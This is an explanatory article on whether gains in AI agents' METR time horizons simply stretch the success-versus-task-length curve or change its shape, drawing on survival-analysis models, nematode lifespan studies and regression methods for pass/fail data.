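# Is AI capability progress a pure rescaling of time to failure?

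## What does it mean to say that progress only stretches time to failure?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps, so it can open files, run code, read the output and try again. Agents finish most tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, but far fewer of those that take a week. If an agent's success rate is plotted against the time tasks take people, the curve starts near 100% and falls towards zero. Each new generation of models handles longer tasks than the last, which moves the curve to the right.

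The newer curve may be the older one stretched along the time axis. In that case, if the new agent completes the same share of forty-minute tasks as the old agent did of ten-minute tasks, the same factor of four holds at an hour and at a day. Or the curve may have changed shape as it moved right. For instance, it may fall more steeply, so that the new agent completes nearly all tasks up to some length and very few longer ones. The rescaling hypothesis is that progress always stretches the curve without changing its shape in any other way.

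### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the public evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes its method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's human time, t, is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

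Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's later practice. Every run ends as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and counts anything below it as a failure. Finally METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h50)^β)

The success curve S(t) is the share of tasks that take a human time t that the agent completes, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50% time horizon, h50, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% and 99% horizons, h80 and h99, are defined the same way.

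According to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR updates its estimates, the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent runs independently for two hours, as people often assume.

METR's first public data set, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST and take from one minute to thirty hours. One HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person nine minutes. Another is to write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading tool, which takes eight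 hours. The remaining seven are RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours.

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, which added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 79 families of related tasks among them. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

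The human times are the weak part of the data. A typical task has been attempted by people about four times, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate because they have no usable measurement. Measurements are scarcest for the long tasks that the newest agents are working on. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the 1.1 suite that take eight hours or more.

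The effect of errors in the recorded task times depends on which tasks they affect. If every task took people twice as long as recorded, every agent's horizon would double, and the ratio between any two agents' horizons would not change. An error confined to the long tasks would matter more. An old agent's curve falls mostly at short task lengths and a new agent's at long ones, so the error would mainly distort the new agent's curve, which would look like a change of form between generations.

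ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for one bias. If METR's stronger recruits worked on the harder tasks, the recorded times are too short, especially for long tasks, and that kind of error is damaging.

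### Where the trend stands

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the whole period, the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Growth since then has been faster. On the 1.1 suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, though these estimates predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure. In January 2026, Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

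The interval around that 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks to pin down the task length at which its success rate fell to one half. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it needed harder tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still growing quickly and are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update also includes open-ended work that calls for judgment, where models did less well.

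The rise in h50 from about one hour in March 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026 is a doubling roughly every three months, close to the 89 days that METR fitted. But these figures track only the point where each agent's curve crosses 50%. This trend alone can't establish the rescaling hypothesis, because it is compatible with almost any behaviour at 80% or 99%.

### Survival, hazard, scale and shape

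The vocabulary for describing the rest of the curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last: patients after a diagnosis, or light bulbs in use. Call the moment of failure T. The survival function is the share of cases still going at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the rate of failing at a given point among cases that have not yet failed. In symbols it is the downward slope of the survival function divided by its height:

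λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Hazard differs from a plain count of failures because it is divided by the height of the survival curve, which is the fraction of cases that haven't yet failed. Few people die at 105 because few live that long, but the hazard at that age is very high. If the hazard is constant, survival decays exponentially, with a fixed half-life. If the hazard falls with time, the longer a case has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment.

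Scale and shape split a survival curve into two parts. The scale is the parameter that stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and h50 serves well for it. The shape is what remains after redrawing the curve in units of its own h50:

S(t) = G(t/h50), with G(1) = 1/2

The function G determines the shape of the curve, but not how far it stretches along the time axis. In METR's formula, G(x) = 1/(1 + x^β), so the shape depends only on β.

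### The hypothesis in symbols

For an older and a newer agent, the rescaling hypothesis reads:

S_new(t) = S_old(t/c)

Each pair of models has one number c, which is the same at every t. Statisticians call this the accelerated failure time (AFT) model, although here a c above 1 means that failure comes later. If the old agent completed 80% of tasks at some length, the new agent completes 80% at c times that length. The same holds for every other percentage, so h50, h80 and h99 all grow by the factor c. On a logarithmic time axis, the whole curve shifts right without changing shape. The hazard becomes λ_new(t) = λ_old(t/c)/c, so the new agent's hazard at time ct is the old agent's hazard at t divided by c. If the relation holds for every pair in a line of models, they all share one G, and h50 alone accounts for every difference between them.

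The invented agents below follow METR's formula. Agents A and B have β = 1 and agent C has β = 2.

| Agent | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | h80 | h99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (h50 = 1 hour, β = 1) | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 15 min | 36 s |
| B (h50 = 4 hours, β = 1) | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1 hour | 2 min 25 s |
| C (h50 = 4 hours, β = 2) | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 2 hours | 24 min |

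Going from agent A to agent B is a pure stretch with c = 4. The tasks in each column are four times as long as those in the column before, so B's success rates are A's moved one column to the right. Both of B's other horizons are also four times A's.

Agents B and C have the same h50 but different shapes. No value of c turns one curve into the other, because matching them at 50% requires c = 1, which leaves the curves unchanged. C is much more reliable than B on short tasks and much less reliable on long ones. B's hazard is highest at the start, at 0.25 per hour, and falls to half that by four hours. C's hazard starts at zero, rises to 0.25 per hour at four hours, and then declines.

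The slope of A and B, β = 1, is close to that of real models. This slope makes h80 a quarter of h50, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### Why "time to failure" is partly a metaphor

METR's data don't record when an agent fails, the way a textbook survival study records when a machine breaks. The time axis shows how long each task takes a human, and the analysis ignores how long the agent took. Each run is scored only as a success or failure, with no record of the step at which a failed run went wrong. An agent's results at one hour and at four hours also come from different tasks, whereas a survival study would follow the same cases from the first hour into the fourth.

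The closest analogue in ordinary survival analysis is a survey that inspects each machine once, at an age that varies between machines, and records whether it still works. Statisticians call these records current-status data and can recover a survival function from them if the machines differ only in age. For agents, the equivalent condition is that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task made up of the same steps. We call this the prefix assumption.

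The first hour of a long task, as METR defines one, may be nothing like a self-contained one-hour task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could divide them among many people. It wants coherent work, and its standard example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix uncovers new problems.

Tasks of the same length can carry very different risks of failure for an agent, although the survival reading also suggests that the risk is the same on every attempt. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% success rate that defines the horizon therefore reflects which tasks the agent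 can do at all, rather than chance variation between attempts.

Another, smaller mismatch is that a survival function can never rise, but an agent could do better on a batch of thirty-minute tasks than on a batch of ten-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian have to assume that the success curve always falls as tasks get longer, because otherwise the horizon might not be a single number.

The hypothesis S_new(t) = S_old(t/c) is still testable, because it relates two success curves, and checking it only requires success rates at different task lengths. But a falling hazard along the fitted curve does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, because the curve pools many tasks and does not follow any single task from start to finish.

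### What a fixed shape would be good for

If every agent's success curve has the same shape, one number per model is enough to predict success rates at every task length. An evaluator could measure h50, where tasks are plentiful and successes and failures are equally common, and use the shared curve to calculate success rates at other lengths.

This would help most at high reliability, where direct measurement is nearly impossible. One of the original study's main authors estimates, in a METR note on the method's limits, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

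METR relies on something like the rescaling hypothesis when it argues in its FAQ that, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, the true horizon at higher reliability should too. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. But both horizons are calculated from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable parameters. METR points out in its note that when an agent improves on hard tasks near its 20% horizon, its fitted 80% horizon can fall even if its performance on easier tasks hasn't changed. The similar doubling times are therefore some evidence that the curve's shape is stable near the middle, but much weaker evidence about its shape at 99% reliability.

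The note also says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. For a manager with such work, agents B and C differ greatly in value. Both would appear on METR's chart at four hours, but one is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 24 minutes, and the other only on tasks of under two and a half minutes.

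## How can a stretched failure curve be told from one that has changed shape?

Telling agent B from agent C requires success rates at several task lengths and a clear idea of how curves look when something other than stretching has changed them. Statisticians usually compare the accelerated failure time (AFT) model with two alternatives: the proportional hazards (PH) model, in which an improvement multiplies the hazard by a constant, and the proportional odds (PO) model, in which it multiplies the odds of success by a constant.

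### Stretching time, multiplying the hazard, multiplying the odds

The accelerated failure time (AFT) model is the rescaling hypothesis, S_new(t) = S_old(t/c), which stretches the old curve to the right by a factor of c. Rodríguez (2001), in *Parametric Survival Models*, compares this to dog years, since one subject goes through the same life as another at a different speed.

Under PH, the new agent's hazard is r times the old agent's at every task length, with r below 1 for a better agent. Success rates then follow a power rule:

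λ_new(t) = r · λ_old(t), so S_new(t) = S_old(t)^r

If r is one half, every success rate becomes its square root. Where the old agent completed 25% of tasks, the new one completes 50%, and where the old one completed 81%, the new one completes 90%. Each point on the curve moves straight up by an amount that depends only on its original height.

PO also moves points straight up, by a different rule:

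S_new(t) / (1 − S_new(t)) = m · S_old(t) / (1 − S_old(t))

With m = 4, a success rate of 50% (odds of one to one) becomes 80% (four to one), and 20% becomes 50%.

The table below compares three improvements to a hypothetical agent, each of which raises its 50% horizon from one hour to four. The original agent has a log-normal success curve, meaning that the logarithm of its time to failure follows a bell curve.

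| Agent | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | h99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.6% | 1 min 18 s |
| AFT, c = 4 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 5 min 12 s |
| PH, r = 0.43 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 27% | 11% | 2 min 15 s |
| PO, m = 4 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 16% | 2% | 3 min 17 s |

The PH agent does worse than the stretched (AFT) agent on short tasks and better on long ones. The AFT and PO agents are much harder to tell apart. Their success rates are within about a point of each other up to four hours, and at 16 hours they are 20% and 16%. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take several hundred independent tasks of that length, far more than METR's suite has. Yet the two agents' 99% horizons differ by more than half.

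### Where the models coincide

For some curves the models are impossible to separate, however much data there is. The best known is the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^κ)

Here a is the scale and κ is the shape. The Weibull hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it falls with time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Stretching the curve by c multiplies a by c and the hazard by c^(−κ) at every t. A stretched Weibull is therefore also a PH model, with r = c^(−κ). A fourfold stretch cuts the hazard to a quarter when κ = 1 and to a half when κ = 0.5.

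Rodríguez shows that the Weibull is the only family with this property, and the argument is short. Suppose that a stretch of any size c also multiplies the hazard by some constant r(c). Stretching by 2 and then by 3 is the same as stretching by 6, so r(6) must equal r(2) times r(3), and likewise for any other pair. The only smooth functions that behave this way are powers, so r(c) = c^(−κ) for some κ. Stretching by c also turns the hazard into λ(t/c)/c, which gives

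λ(t/c)/c = c^(−κ) · λ(t)

This holds for every c, including c = t. Putting that in gives λ(t) = λ(1) · t^(κ−1), which is the Weibull hazard.

The same reasoning applied to odds leads to the log-logistic curve, which METR fits. Its odds of failure are (t/h50)^β, so a stretch by c multiplies the odds of success by c^β. As Rodríguez also notes, the log-logistic is the only family that is both AFT and PO. For example, agent B's odds of success are four times agent A's at every task length.

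On a plot of log(−log S) against log t for the two agents, multiplying the hazard shifts the curve vertically and stretching time shifts it horizontally. A Weibull curve is a straight line on this plot, with slope κ, so a shift down looks the same as a shift to the right. If the vertical axis shows the log-odds of success instead, proportional odds (PO) produces the vertical shift, and the log-logistic curve is the straight line with the same ambiguity.

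So a Weibull fit with a common κ for every agent is no evidence for AFT over PH, and a log-logistic fit with a common β is no evidence for AFT over PO. The choice between AFT and PO would not matter if the curves were exactly log-logistic, because the two would then make identical predictions. But real success curves are at best roughly log-logistic, and the predictions differ where the approximation is poor.

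Bends in the curve distinguish the models. If a new agent's curve were the old one stretched tenfold, a jump at one minute for the old agent should appear at ten minutes for the new one. A jump that stays at one minute for every agent looks like a vertical slide. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which all take under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. The change from one collection of tasks to another may explain this jump, so it isn't strong evidence about the agents.

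### Checks when failure times are known

Where a study records the moment of each failure, several standard checks are available.

Rocke (2024), in *Parametric Survival Models*, plots log(−log S) against log time to check a single Weibull fit, since the points should lie near a straight line with slope κ. With two groups, a constant vertical gap between the curves supports proportional hazards, whether or not the curves are straight, and a constant horizontal gap supports accelerated failure time. On a plot of log-odds, a constant vertical gap supports proportional odds. A more general version, which Rodríguez attributes to the demographer Brass, has no time axis. It plots one group's log-odds of failure against the other's at the same ages, and proportional odds predicts a straight line with a slope of 1.

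Schoenfeld residuals test PH more formally. They come from David Cox's regression method, introduced in *Regression Models and Life-Tables* (1972), which estimates r without assuming any form for the underlying hazard. At each failure, the method compares the run that failed with all the runs still going at that moment. If the fitted model puts 30% of the total risk at that moment on the new agent's runs, the residual is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when one of those runs fails and −0.3 when one of the old agent's runs fails. Under PH, these residuals average zero at all times. A trend in them means the ratio of the two hazards is changing.

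A pure stretch can fail this test badly. Agent B's hazard is a quarter of agent A's at the start, five-eighths at four hours, and nearly equal on very long tasks. The residuals would trend upwards, and an analyst would correctly reject PH even though B's failure curve is exactly A's with time stretched by four. Rejecting PH therefore counts against the rescaling hypothesis only if the curves are known to be Weibull.

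A quantile-quantile plot tests AFT directly. For each percentage, it plots the time at which the new agent's curve crosses that percentage against the time at which the old agent's curve does. Under AFT, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope c. Suppose agent A crosses 80%, 50% and 20% at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. Agent B crosses them at one, four and 16 hours, which is always four times A's time, so its points lie on such a line. Agent C crosses them at two, four and eight hours, so its ratio to A falls from eight to four to two, and its points don't lie on any straight line through the origin.

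A simpler check is to divide each agent's times by its own h50 and draw the curves on top of each other. For example, *A universal transcriptomic signature of age reveals the temporal scaling of Caenorhabditis* reports that survival curves for strains of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with average adult lifespans from 17 to 160 days come together once age is expressed as a fraction of lifespan. This kind of overlay makes the hypothesis look slightly better than it should, because dividing by h50 forces the curves to meet at 50%, which leaves all the evidence in the tails.

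### The nematode experiments

*The temporal scaling of Caenorhabditis elegans ageing* (Stroustrup, Anthony and colleagues, 2016) reports an unusually thorough test of AFT in the same worm. The researchers used automated imaging to record deaths in large populations under many different treatments. Temperature alone produced a wide range of lifespans, with the mean falling 40-fold between 20 °C and 33 °C.

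They fitted the regression log(lifespan) = treatment effect + residual. If a treatment only stretches or shrinks time, removing its effect should leave the residuals with the same distribution in every group. They compared these distributions using a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves, adapted to handle animals whose deaths went unrecorded. The procedure doesn't assume that lifespans follow a Weibull or any other family of distributions, so choosing the wrong family couldn't make a stretched curve appear to have changed shape.

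Most treatments rescaled the survival curve. These included temperature changes within 19–30 °C and within 30.5–33 °C, a diet of UV-inactivated bacteria, doses of an oxidant up to 3 mM, and mutations in five genes that affect lifespan, among them *daf-2*, which encodes the worm's insulin receptor.

Scaling broke in four cases:

- Crossing about 30 °C changed the curve's shape. Above 30.5 °C the hazard levelled off more at late ages, which is what a more varied population would produce.
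- The oxidant at 6 mM caused a significant deviation (P = 0.0009).
- The *eat-2* mutation, which disrupts feeding, increased the spread of lifespans by more than it increased the mean.
- The *nuo-6* mutation, which impairs the mitochondria, had a similar effect.

Worms with either mutation had a curve of a different shape from the normal worm's, but changing the temperature still only rescaled it, with warming making it shorter. Similarly, a new training method might change the shape of AI agents' failure curve once, and later models trained by the same method might then only stretch it.

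The team tested a second prediction. If temperature changes only the speed of a single ageing process, a spell of warmth early in life should use up a fixed amount of the worm's remaining time, shifting the later survival curve earlier by a set number of days without changing its spread. For a stay of length τ, the predicted shift is τ(1 − 1/λ), where λ is the scale factor for a whole life at that temperature. The worms spent 3.2 days at their first temperature. From the observed shifts, the team estimated the stay at 3.38 ± 0.17 days in one set of transfers and 3.16 ± 0.14 in the other. This is much better evidence than another pair of matching curves, because it tests the same theory against the size of a different effect.

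Replication was essential because an experimenter with one population per temperature would have found many changes of shape that temperature had not caused. Even repeat populations kept at 20 °C had failure curves that differed significantly in shape, because of small, uncontrolled differences in conditions. Among the temperature effects, only the break near 30 °C remained after comparison across replicates.

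Results that support temporal scaling are less decisive than results that reject it. A large P value means only that the test found no difference, and for some of the insulin-pathway mutants Stroustrup and colleagues report only that P was above 0.015. Temporal scaling also isn't universal in these worms. In *Changes in ferrous iron and glutathione promote ferroptosis and frailty in aging*, which combined eight independent experiments, two drugs lengthened life without rescaling it, one mainly by improving survival late in life and the other mainly by improving it in midlife.

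Researchers also disagree about what scaling implies. Stroustrup and colleagues concluded that each treatment must change every determinant of the risk of death to the same extent. *Invariant death* (Frank, Ronce and Nee, 2016) disputes this with counterexamples in which an animal passes through several stages on the way to death. If each stage is slow, the hazard is roughly the product of all the stage rates times a power of age, which is the Weibull form. Doubling the rate of a single stage doubles the hazard at every age, and on a Weibull curve that is the same as shrinking time. A perfectly stretched curve can therefore come from changing only one part of the process.

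### Regression on successes and failures

Agent data has no failure times, which rules out most of these checks. Without them, an evaluator can't compute Schoenfeld residuals or compare residual lifespans with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. An evaluator can still group tasks by length and plot the log-odds of success for each group, but a group in which the agent succeeded every time can't be plotted because its log-odds are infinite.

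Regression avoids this problem. Jewell (2005), in *Correspondences between Regression Models for Complex Binary Outcomes and Those for Structured*, describes the link between survival models and yes-or-no data, crediting it to Doksum and Gasko. Agent results are current-status data, with the time a human needs for the task as the inspection time. For such data, every survival model implies a regression for the yes-or-no outcome, and the coefficients mean the same thing in both. The method assumes that inspection times are unrelated to failure times, which would be false if an evaluator included only the easier kinds of long task.

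For agent j, the two regressions that matter here are:

log[S_j(t) / (1 − S_j(t))] = a_j − β_j · log t

log[−log S_j(t)] = b_j + κ_j · log t

The top line is ordinary logistic regression, which uses a logit link, and gives a log-logistic success curve. The line below it uses the complementary log-log link and gives a Weibull curve. This second link is asymmetric, so the software must treat failure as the event, because coding success as the event would fit a different curve.

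The test for a change of shape is whether agents need different slopes. For two agents, define a variable "new" that is 1 for the new agent and 0 for the old, and fit

log-odds of success = a + d · new − (β + g · new) · log t

The term g is the agent-by-slope interaction. If g is zero, both agents have the same β, and the new curve is the old one stretched by c = exp(d/β). If g is positive, the new agent's curve falls more steeply, as agent C's does. For a series of agents, the analyst fits one version of the model with a shared slope and another with a separate slope for each agent, then tests whether the extra slopes improve the fit by more than chance would. Kwa and colleagues' original method gives each agent its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian write out both versions for 26 agents, with 52 parameters for separate slopes and 27 for a shared one.

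A nonzero g can arise even if the rescaling hypothesis is true, because the assumed family may be wrong. Every agent attempts tasks from the same suite, so a weak agent mostly faces tasks longer than its horizon and a strong agent mostly faces shorter ones. The regression is therefore fitted to different parts of the curve for different agents. Suppose the true curves are all the same Weibull with κ = 0.6, stretched by different amounts. On a log-odds plot, this curve has a slope of 0.6 on very short tasks, 0.83 at the 50% horizon and 1.9 where success is down to 5%. Logistic regression would give the weak agent a higher β than the strong one, although their shapes are identical. If the true curves are log-logistic and the analyst fits Weibulls, the error is reversed, and the weak agent gets the lower κ. Fitting both is a useful check, since a difference in slopes is more credible if it has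 the same sign under both links.

A flexible curve avoids the choice of family. Jewell and van der Laan (2002), in *Current Status Data*, review methods that leave its form unspecified. But the analyst still has to decide how agents may differ from each other. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models replaces log t with a smooth function that all agents share:

log-odds of success = a_j − β · f(log t)

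Agents in this model differ only in a_j, so one agent's odds are a constant multiple of another's at every length. That is PO. Unless f is a straight line, it isn't AFT, even though all the agents share f and β. A flexible AFT model would have to move the function sideways:

log-odds of success = −g(log t − log h_j)

Here g is a shared function that equals zero when t = h_j, so h_j is agent j's 50% horizon. Comparing how well these two models predict new results would test the rescaling hypothesis more directly than comparing slopes. When someone reports that one shared curve fits every agent, it is worth checking in which direction the curve was allowed to shift.

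### Repeated runs and related tasks

Standard regression software treats every run as independent, which would make a difference in slopes look far more certain than it is. For example, GPT-5's results near its horizon were mixed on only a third of the tasks. If its chance of success on those tasks was one half, the correlation between two runs on the same task is about 0.67. A group of n runs with correlation ρ carries about as much information about the success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, so six runs on the same task carry about as much as 1.4 independent runs.

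Related tasks cause the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent that can solve one variant of a puzzle can usually solve the others. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks, but this doesn't correct the estimate's margin of error.

Kwa and colleagues use a three-level bootstrap. They draw task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, refit the curves, and repeat this 10,000 times. To test for a change of shape, an analyst should fit both agents' curves to the same draw each time and record the difference between their slopes. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between agents, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's horizon. Using the same draw for both agents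 cancels much of this shared error.

Nguyen and Fithian build the dependence into one of their models instead. The model gives each task family and each task its own random difficulty, and allows further correlation between repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. The difficulty terms also change what the slope means, because a curve for tasks of known difficulty is steeper than one averaged over easy and hard tasks of the same length. Slopes from this model are therefore not directly comparable with those from METR's.

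### Converting slopes into horizons

Slopes also come in different units. Solving METR's formula for the task length at which success equals q gives

h_q = h50 · ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

At q = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, so h50/h80 = 4^(1/β). At q = 0.99 it is 1/99, so h50/h99 = 99^(1/β). In these formulas, β is measured against the natural logarithm of time. METR's published slopes are often given as the change in log-odds per doubling of task length. Dividing those slopes by ln 2 (0.693) gives β.

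METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the original study's average slope as roughly 0.6. It also says that a slope of 0.25 multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28 for each doubling of task length. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, the slope must be in log-odds per doubling. The average β is then 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87, and h50/h80 is 4^(1/0.87), or about 5. This agrees with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. Using 0.6 as β would give a ratio of about 10.

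| Slope per doubling | β | Odds of failure multiply per doubling by | h50/h80 | h50/h99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 47 | about 340,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.49 | 11 | about 2,900 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.82 | 5.0 | about 200 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 2.23 | 3.3 | 54 |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | 2.72 | 2.6 | 24 |

METR treats slopes below 0.25 as too shallow for a time horizon to mean much, and the top row shows why. Among the other slopes, modest differences in slope barely affect h80 but greatly affect h99. Raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.8 shrinks the ratio of h50 to h80 by a factor of 1.5, and the ratio of h50 to h99 by a factor of nearly four.

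The choice of link also matters at 99% reliability. For a Weibull curve, h50/h80 is 3.11^(1/κ) and h50/h99 is 69^(1/κ). With a κ of about 0.7, h50 is five times h80, the same as for a log-logistic curve with METR's average slope. The two curves therefore agree at both points and would be hard to tell apart by regression. But h50 is about 400 times h99 on the Weibull curve and about 200 times h99 on the log-logistic. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of under two minutes according to the Weibull curve, and on tasks of three and a half minutes according to the log-logistic.

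## What kinds of improvement would stretch the curve, and what kinds would bend it?

Longer tasks contain more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned that observation into a model with one number per agent. Suppose a task breaks down into subtasks that each take a person a time d. The agent fails each subtask with probability ε, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the whole task. A task of human time t then requires t/d successes in a row:

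S(t) = (1 − ε)^(t/d)

Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon:

h50 = d · ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε))

Putting h50 back into the first equation removes both ε and d:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

This is exponential decay. The hazard is constant, h50 is the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The success rate doesn't depend on the size of the subtasks, so an hour's work can be counted as six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

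In this model, lowering the error per step only stretches the curve. An agent that fails 5% of five-minute subtasks has a half-life of 68 minutes. If its successor fails 2.5% of them, the half-life becomes 137 minutes, and the horizons at all other success rates grow by the same factor of about two.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. Since h80 = h50 · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. Comparing by eye, he judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's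 log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, and he called for a formal comparison.

Cutting the hazard k-fold at all times stretches the survival curve k-fold only if the hazard is constant, although Ord adds in the web version of the essay that this holds for a curve of any shape. For agent A from the earlier tables (h50 of one hour, β = 1), halving the hazard at every task length triples h50, multiplies h80 by 2.25 and doubles h99.

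### Task length as a chess rating

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposed a rival model in which long tasks are hard mainly because they are more likely to contain one very hard step. The model treats an attempt as a contest between agent and task. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo chess ratings, a player with score A has odds of A to B of beating a player with score B.

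Hilton derives those odds from a lottery. The task draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent wins with probability n_M/(n_M + n_T). If n_T is proportional to human time, this becomes

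S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h50)

which is METR's curve with β fixed at 1. Doubling n_M doubles every horizon, so progress is again a pure stretch. The 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the 15 minutes that METR found.

Hilton checked the predicted slope by running METR's code on 14 models. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for an early GPT-3.5 model, with an average of 0.86. Hilton expected values a little below 1, because errors in the recorded human times flatten the fitted curve. People had a much lower slope, 0.56. Ord had already noticed that people's success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. A log-logistic curve with Hilton's human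 slope gives 24%.

For agents, the two models differ most on long tasks. At four times the horizon, Ord's curve predicts a 6% chance of success and Hilton's 20%. At ten times the horizon, they predict 0.1% and 9%. The data of early 2025 could hardly distinguish them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours, but there were only six samples in that range. At three hours, Ord's curve predicts 12% success and Hilton's 25%. At those rates, six independent attempts would all fail 46% of the time under Ord's model and 18% under Hilton's.

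Each model leaves out something obvious. As Hilton says, Ord's ignores recovery from small errors, and Hilton's own ignores failures on steps easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that it would be more natural for an agent to face the subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success, and described the constant hazard as a null hypothesis that would eventually be beaten. (By February 2026, Ord had concluded that agents' hazards probably decline as a task goes on.)

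### Why would the 50% and 80% horizons rise together?

Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute started from the parallel trends. An 80% success rate demands much more robust behaviour than 50%, so it is surprising that the two horizons double at the same rate. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, splits a task into n necessary steps and lets p_i be the chance of doing step i well enough, given that the earlier steps went well. The success rate is the product of these chances, which can be rewritten as an exponential of a sum:

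S = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n = exp(−(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n)), where s_i = −ln p_i

The quantity s_i is the surprisal of step i, and it is large when success at that step is unlikely. Up to this point the equation is an identity and assumes nothing about agents. Ududec then assumes that the sum grows, apart from noise, as a power of task length, multiplied by one factor for the model and another for the task:

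s_1 + … + s_n = A_model · B_task · t^α

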